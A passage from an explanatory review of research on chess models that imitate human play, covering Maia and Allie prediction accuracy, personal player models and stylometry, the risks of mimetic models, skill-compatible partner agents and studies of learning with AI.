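Maia-3 and Allie 2.0 are statistically tied in accuracy, even though Allie 2.0 has about 70 times as many parameters. Maia-2 predicted about 50% of moves on the same positions. Maia-3 fell behind on random positions from games of every speed, including time scrambles. For players rated 2200 to 2400, it predicted 56.4% of moves, compared with 57.3% for Chessbook-1 and 60.1% for Allie 2.0, both of which use clock information.

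Marcus faults Maia-3 for playing too strongly at low ratings and ignoring the clock, and Allie 2.0 for strength that drifts at both ends of the rating range. The accuracy results are fairly easy to trust because they don't favour Marcus's own model. The strength scores need an independent check because they favour that model and use a scale Marcus devised. Dziwniel and Lu's experiment already provides an independent check on the complaint about the clock.

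### Why good predictions can give the wrong strength

Accuracy counts every position equally, but a single bad move can decide a game. Marcus gives the extreme example of a model that always assigns 95% to the right move and 5% to a strange blunder. Its top prediction would always be right, but if it chose moves according to those probabilities, it would blunder about twice in a 40-move game and finish only 13% of such games without a blunder.

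Always playing the most likely move gets rid of strange blunders, but it also removes many ordinary human mistakes, which is why Maia 1100 beats 1100-rated players. The released software, CSSLab's *Maia-3*, has a temperature setting that controls how strongly it favors likely moves. At 0 it always plays its top prediction, and at 1 it picks moves according to their probabilities. At 0.5, three moves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would become 78%, 20% and 2%. Lowering the temperature usually makes the program stronger, but one setting may not suit both beginners and experts.

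Allie's developers measured how much a bot that predicts human moves well can still differ in strength from the players it imitates. They collected 7,483 Blitz games on Lichess between 2,412 people and several bots, including Maia-1 with its network matched to the opponent's rating. For each group of opponents, they compared each bot's results with those expected of a player at their level.

| Bot | Accuracy | Average error in strength | Performance against 2500-rated players |
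|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-1 | 51.6% | 146 points | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 127 points | 2136 |
| Allie, same search for every move | 55.9% | 80 points | 2318 |
| Allie, longer search where people think longer | 55.9% | 49 points | 2528 |

Allie without search predicted people's moves with an accuracy 4 percentage points higher than Maia-1's, yet it performed no better against 2500-rated opponents. Searching longer in difficult positions improved its performance against those opponents by nearly 400 rating points, but raised its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Allie's developers observed that the versions without search lost pieces in ways that strong players do not. A strong opponent can win after one such mistake, but these mistakes are too rare to have much effect on average accuracy over 884,049 positions.

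## Can models of human play help AI work with people?

The Maia networks predict what a typical player at a given rating will do, but a coach or teammate deals with one particular person. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) set out to model individual players, though they suspected that one person's moves would not be distinctive enough for a personal model to do much better than a model of the whole population.

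### Fine-tuning Maia on one player

The team chose 400 Lichess players, rated between 1000 and 2000, who had each played at least 20,000 Blitz games. For each player, they fine-tuned a copy of Maia 1900 by continuing its training on 80% of that player's games. They let this training change every layer because freezing some layers made the results worse. Starting from a Maia closer to the player's rating made little difference.

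On games held back from training, the personal models were 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the best Maia-1 network for each player. The advantage lasted all game, even though by ply 30 only 0.02% of positions had appeared in the training games, so memorized openings do not explain it. The advantage also held for moves of every quality, from the best to serious blunders.

The method needs a huge number of games, as tests that included less active players showed.

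| Games played | Nearest Maia-1 network | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With only 1,000 games, fine-tuning made the predictions worse, probably because the network learned patterns that were specific to the small sample. Early attempts to model grandmasters did not bring the same gains.

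### Recognizing players from their moves

The personal models can also be used to identify who played a set of games. The team ran all 400 models on the games and picked the player whose model predicted the most moves. Given 100 games, this method identified the right player 98.3% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing.

A few percentage points of extra accuracy per move are enough for this because the difference adds up. A player makes roughly 4,000 moves in a hundred games. A model that is right 55% of the time would predict about 2,200 of them, and one that is right 50% of the time would predict about 2,000. Chance would typically shift either total by only about 32.

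When the team used only the player's blunders, the success rate was 98.9%. The increase comes to two or three players out of 400, which is too small to show that mistakes are more revealing than good moves. They seem to be about as revealing, which means that people make their own characteristic mistakes as well as those typical of their level. McIlroy-Young and colleagues saw a use for this in teaching. If a player's personal model predicts a mistake that the general Maia does not, the player is likely to repeat it, while others at that level avoid it.

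In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues built a network solely to identify people from their decisions, a task they call behavioural stylometry. They adapted a method for recognizing speakers by voice. The network turns each game into a list of 512 numbers, and training makes lists from the same player's games more similar and lists from different players' games less similar. A player's profile is the average of the lists from 100 games, and the program matches an unknown player to the candidate with the closest profile.

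Among 2,844 candidates, this method identified the right player 98% of the time from whole games and 86% of the time without the first 15 moves. A much simpler program that compared only a few consecutive moves from each game was right 93% of the time using opening moves, but 24% using later ones. Players are therefore easiest to identify by their choice of openings, but their later decisions are distinctive too. The network was just as accurate for players whose games it had never trained on. It was less accurate for elite players, identifying 31% of them from a pool of 2,157.

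### Twenty games instead of 5,000

The stylometry network needs few games but can't predict moves. Personal Maia models can, but fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played the 5,000 games they require, which would take about 1,000 hours. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, brought the requirement down to about 20 games with Maia4All, which is based on Maia-2 and works in three steps:

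1. The team gave personal embeddings to 1,100 very active players, 100 from each of Maia-2's 11 rating groups, and fine-tuned the whole network on their games.
2. For a new player, a second network estimates which of the 1,100 the player most resembles. A weighted average of their embeddings becomes the new player's starting point.
3. Training on the new player's own games then adjusts this embedding and leaves the rest of the network alone.

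With 20 games, Maia4All predicted 53.2% of a new player's moves, compared with 51.5% for ordinary Maia-2 and 51.9% for Maia-2 fine-tuned directly on the same games. Its 1.7-point gain over Maia-2 is about what the older method achieved with 5,000 games, though on different players. With 500 games, the gain grew only to 2.2 points, around half of what the older method achieved for its most active players. Twenty games seem to be enough for a rough model of a player, based mostly on similar players.

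The second network also identified the right person out of the 1,100 in 89% of cases, given about 20 games. The test used people the network had trained on, so it is weak evidence of how easily the method would identify someone new.

### Does accuracy capture a player's style?

Accuracy does not measure how well a model reproduces the variety in a person's choices. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette raised this objection in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (May 2026) and proposed another measure. They fine-tuned Maia-2 embeddings for 16 famous players, including Fischer, Karpov and Kasparov. They then represented each move by the board before and after it, reduced that to a point on a two-dimensional map, and divided the map into a 15-by-15 grid. Their measure compares the proportions of the model's moves and the player's moves that fall in each square. It is 0 if the proportions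 are identical and 1 if no square contains moves from both.

| Model | Accuracy | Difference from the player |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Fine-tuned Maia-2 | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Fine-tuned Maia-2 with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |

The new measure rates one version as the best imitation even though it gets almost three-quarters of the moves wrong. The measure did separate players, since two sets of games by the same player never differed by more than 0.069, while games by different players always differed by at least 0.101. But a model could score well by making the right mix of moves in the wrong positions. Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that search may simply have smoothed the distribution of moves. The 19-point loss of accuracy is also suspicious, because Jacob and colleagues lost only a few points even with the settings that gave search the most freedom.

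The objection to accuracy is still fair. Perplexity partly addresses it, because perplexity is lower when a model spreads its probability over the moves a player chooses between. Maia4All also improved on Maia-2 by this measure, from 4.53 to 4.30 with 20 games.

### The risks of imitating individuals

*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) examines what could go wrong with programs that imitate a specific person in new situations. The obvious danger is impersonation, where someone mistakes the model for the person. Most of the paper, however, is about problems that remain when everyone knows which participants are models.

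A chess player could practice against a model of a future opponent, taking moves back or having a superhuman engine search the model for weaknesses. Players have always studied their opponents' games, but a model would generalize from those games for them, giving them an unfair advantage if only one side had it. Outside chess, a job applicant could rehearse an interview dozens of times with a model of the interviewer. Finding out what sways a person normally means revealing something about yourself, and rehearsing with a model removes that risk, which makes manipulation easier. The team doubts that training only on public data settles the question of consent, since people who publish their games or messages have not necessarily agreed to this use of them.

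A model can also replace the person it imitates. A tutoring company might use a model of a popular tutor instead of the tutor, who would then lose work because of qualities that no generic program had. Greater accuracy makes some of these harms worse. People will blame the program if a crude imitation does something foolish or offensive, but they may treat the same behaviour from an accurate imitation as evidence about the person.

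In chess, the most immediate concern is privacy. Many players keep a second, anonymous account to try out ideas, and stylometry could link it to their main one. Changing openings offers some protection. When the stylometry team split a player's games with White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two profiles were on average as far apart as profiles of different people. Personal models might also help cheats avoid detection, although the models would play no better than the people they imitate.

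### A strong partner for a weak player

A program that can predict a person's mistakes could use those predictions to help that person. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two team games. The paper calls a program skill-compatible if it plays well and leaves positions that a weaker partner can handle. In both games, each side paired a strong program with Maia 1100, which stood in for a weak human player.

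In the first game, which the researchers call Stochastic Tag Team, a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it, and the partners cannot consult. In the second, an existing variant called Hand and Brain, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak one chooses a move for a piece of that type. The opposing team paired another Maia 1100 with a version of Leela that the researchers rated at about 3050, higher than any human.

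They built three kinds of strong partner:

- The tree agent is Maia 1100 with tree search added. Because Maia's predictions guide the search, it expects the sort of moves that weak players make.
- The expector uses models of the other players to simulate what they will do. In the coin-toss game it looks two plies past its own move, averages over the four ways the coin could fall, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In the other game it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
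- The attuned agent is Leela's own network, fine-tuned on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

An example with invented numbers shows how the expector chooses a piece in Hand and Brain. One knight move gives the team an 80% chance of winning, every other knight move gives 40%, and any rook move gives 60%. An engine that assumes perfect play would name the knight. But if Maia finds the right knight move only a quarter of the time, naming the knight gives the team a 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50% chance of winning, so the expector names the rook.

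The table shows how each agent scored against Leela, with a draw counting as half a win. In the last row, Maia 1100 plays the strong partner's role.

| Strong partner | Coin-toss game | Hand and Brain | Ordinary chess, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% and 4.5% (one version per game) |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

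All three agents beat Leela in both team games but lost to it heavily at ordinary chess. The tree agent rarely scored against Leela one-on-one, yet it was the better partner. Maia's own results show that being weak and similar to the partner isn't enough to make an agent a good one.

In the coin-toss games, the expector's moves were slightly worse than Leela's: they lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the expector's Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. The expector therefore gained more from its partner's and opponents' moves than it gave up on its own.

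### Helping a partner or tricking an opponent

Some of that difference came from making the game harder for the opposing team's Maia. Hamade and colleagues built one version of the expector that could only set traps for the opposing Maia, which scored 62.5%, and another that could only help its own Maia, which scored 57.0%. In Hand and Brain, the tree agent's choices of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse than Maia's unaided moves, but the agent won by drawing bigger mistakes from its opponents. These scores therefore overstate how much the agents would help a weak partner in a task with no weak opponent to exploit.

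The agents also had an unusually good model of their partner. To see how much this mattered, the team replaced the partner, Maia 1100, with personal models of 23 Lichess players and let the expector use only the general Maia nearest each player's rating. The expector's median score fell to 53.3%, though it still won clearly with 18 of the 23. With two other players, it scored 57% and 53% using a general Maia, and 68% and 66.5% using the player's own model. This is the best evidence so far that modelling individuals would be useful to a partner.

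The expector and attuned agents designed for Maia both lost, scoring 44%, when their partner was a weakened Stockfish about as strong as Maia 1100. Designing an agent for a partner's strength does not help much if the partner plays differently than the design assumes.

No people played in any of these games. The personal models are closer to a real player than Maia 1100 is, but the team fine-tuned them from Maia, so they are probably more like the general Maia than a person is. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), which also used Maia as a substitute for a person, checked whether Maia stayed human-like in positions reached by a Maia–Leela team. Compared with Leela, Maia favoured captures, checks and castling, as people tend to, but it did not share their reluctance to move pieces backwards.

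In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), participants played with a 1500-level Maia as a teammate and decided what role to give it. The researchers chose Maia partly because it makes mistakes, so participants could not trust it blindly. They were studying when people hand over control, and the Maia they used did not take its partner into account.

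### Does training with Maia improve people's chess?

The project has promoted Maia as a teaching aid from the start. In the University of Toronto's *To err is not just human*, Anderson described a personal Maia that would point out mistakes it could predict a player would repeat. The Maia website now calls the original model "ideal for training, game analysis, and even coaching". But as of December 2026, no one appears to have published a controlled trial testing whether people improve more by training with Maia than by training some other way.

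The nearest experiment tested how access to hints affects learning. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave more than 200 chess-club students 12 weeks of practice against an unnamed engine adjusted to their level. Everyone received automatic alerts at critical moments, and a randomly chosen group could also press a button to see the best move. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, students with the button improved by 30% and those without it by 64%. By the end, students with the button were using it every three or four moves. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, adds that both groups learned more than students outside the study, who had no access to the platform. The experiment shows that who controls the hints affects how much students learn. It can't show whether a human-like opponent is better than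 an ordinary engine of the same strength, because every student had the same kind of opponent.

Two other studies indirectly support parts of the Maia idea. Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* followed 52,000 online players and found that they played better after computer feedback on failures and worse after feedback on successes. Players mostly sought feedback on their successes, so a tool that directed them to their predictable mistakes might help. *Training with AI Competing Against Humans* (2023) reports that players with access to chess computers were worse at exploiting human opponents' blunders, and suggests that they had seen fewer blunders in training. An opponent that makes human mistakes could supply those blunders, provided it picks moves according to their predicted probabilities instead of always playing the most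 likely one.

### Imitating people and doing what they want

The word "alignment" has two meanings in this research. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg use it to mean behavioural alignment, or matching human behaviour at a chosen level of skill. In AI safety it usually means that a system pursues the goals people want it to pursue. The two can conflict, because a perfect imitation of a player would blunder as the player does, even though the player wants to win.

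The expector uses Maia to predict what its partner will do and Leela's estimate of the winning chances to judge which outcomes are good. Only Leela's estimate contains information about what the partner wants, and that information comes from the rules of chess. Maia's training would not reveal a person's aims if they were unknown or disputed. The traps also show that the same predictions can be used against people as easily as to help them, so better models of behaviour would make both well-intentioned and manipulative systems more effective.

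### Beyond chess

Hamade and colleagues compare the coin-toss game to a self-driving car that must be ready to hand control to its driver at any moment, but they say their experiments do not test other fields. They consider the tree agent specific to chess and the expector hard to run when actions are continuous, as in steering. They still expect two ideas to carry over: predicting a partner's next few actions, and training a strong system alongside a partner of the intended skill.

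That seems reasonable for the ideas, but they are unusually easy to apply in chess. The expector needs to know which actions are possible and what each leads to, which the rules of chess specify exactly. It also needs to know how good the result is, which an engine estimates better than any person, and what the partner will probably do next, which can be learned from millions of recorded games by players with precise ratings. A driving system might have good data on what drivers do and a fairly clear aim of avoiding crashes. In medicine, though, doctors have no Elo rating, the results of a decision may take years to appear, and patients may want different things.

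Tang and colleagues made one small attempt outside games, applying the Maia4All method to the language model Llama 3.1. In place of the 1,100 chess players, they used 100 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. They then adapted the model to 30 other authors, using about 2,000 tokens of text from each, or a few pages. This gave a perplexity of 16.55, better than the 16.84 from adapting the model directly. Starting from the most similar writers improved the predictions for 22 of the 30 authors and made them slightly worse for the other eight. The team measured only how well the model predicted the authors' text, not whether readers would recognize the style. The method also needs a starting group of people with long records, which a new field may not have.
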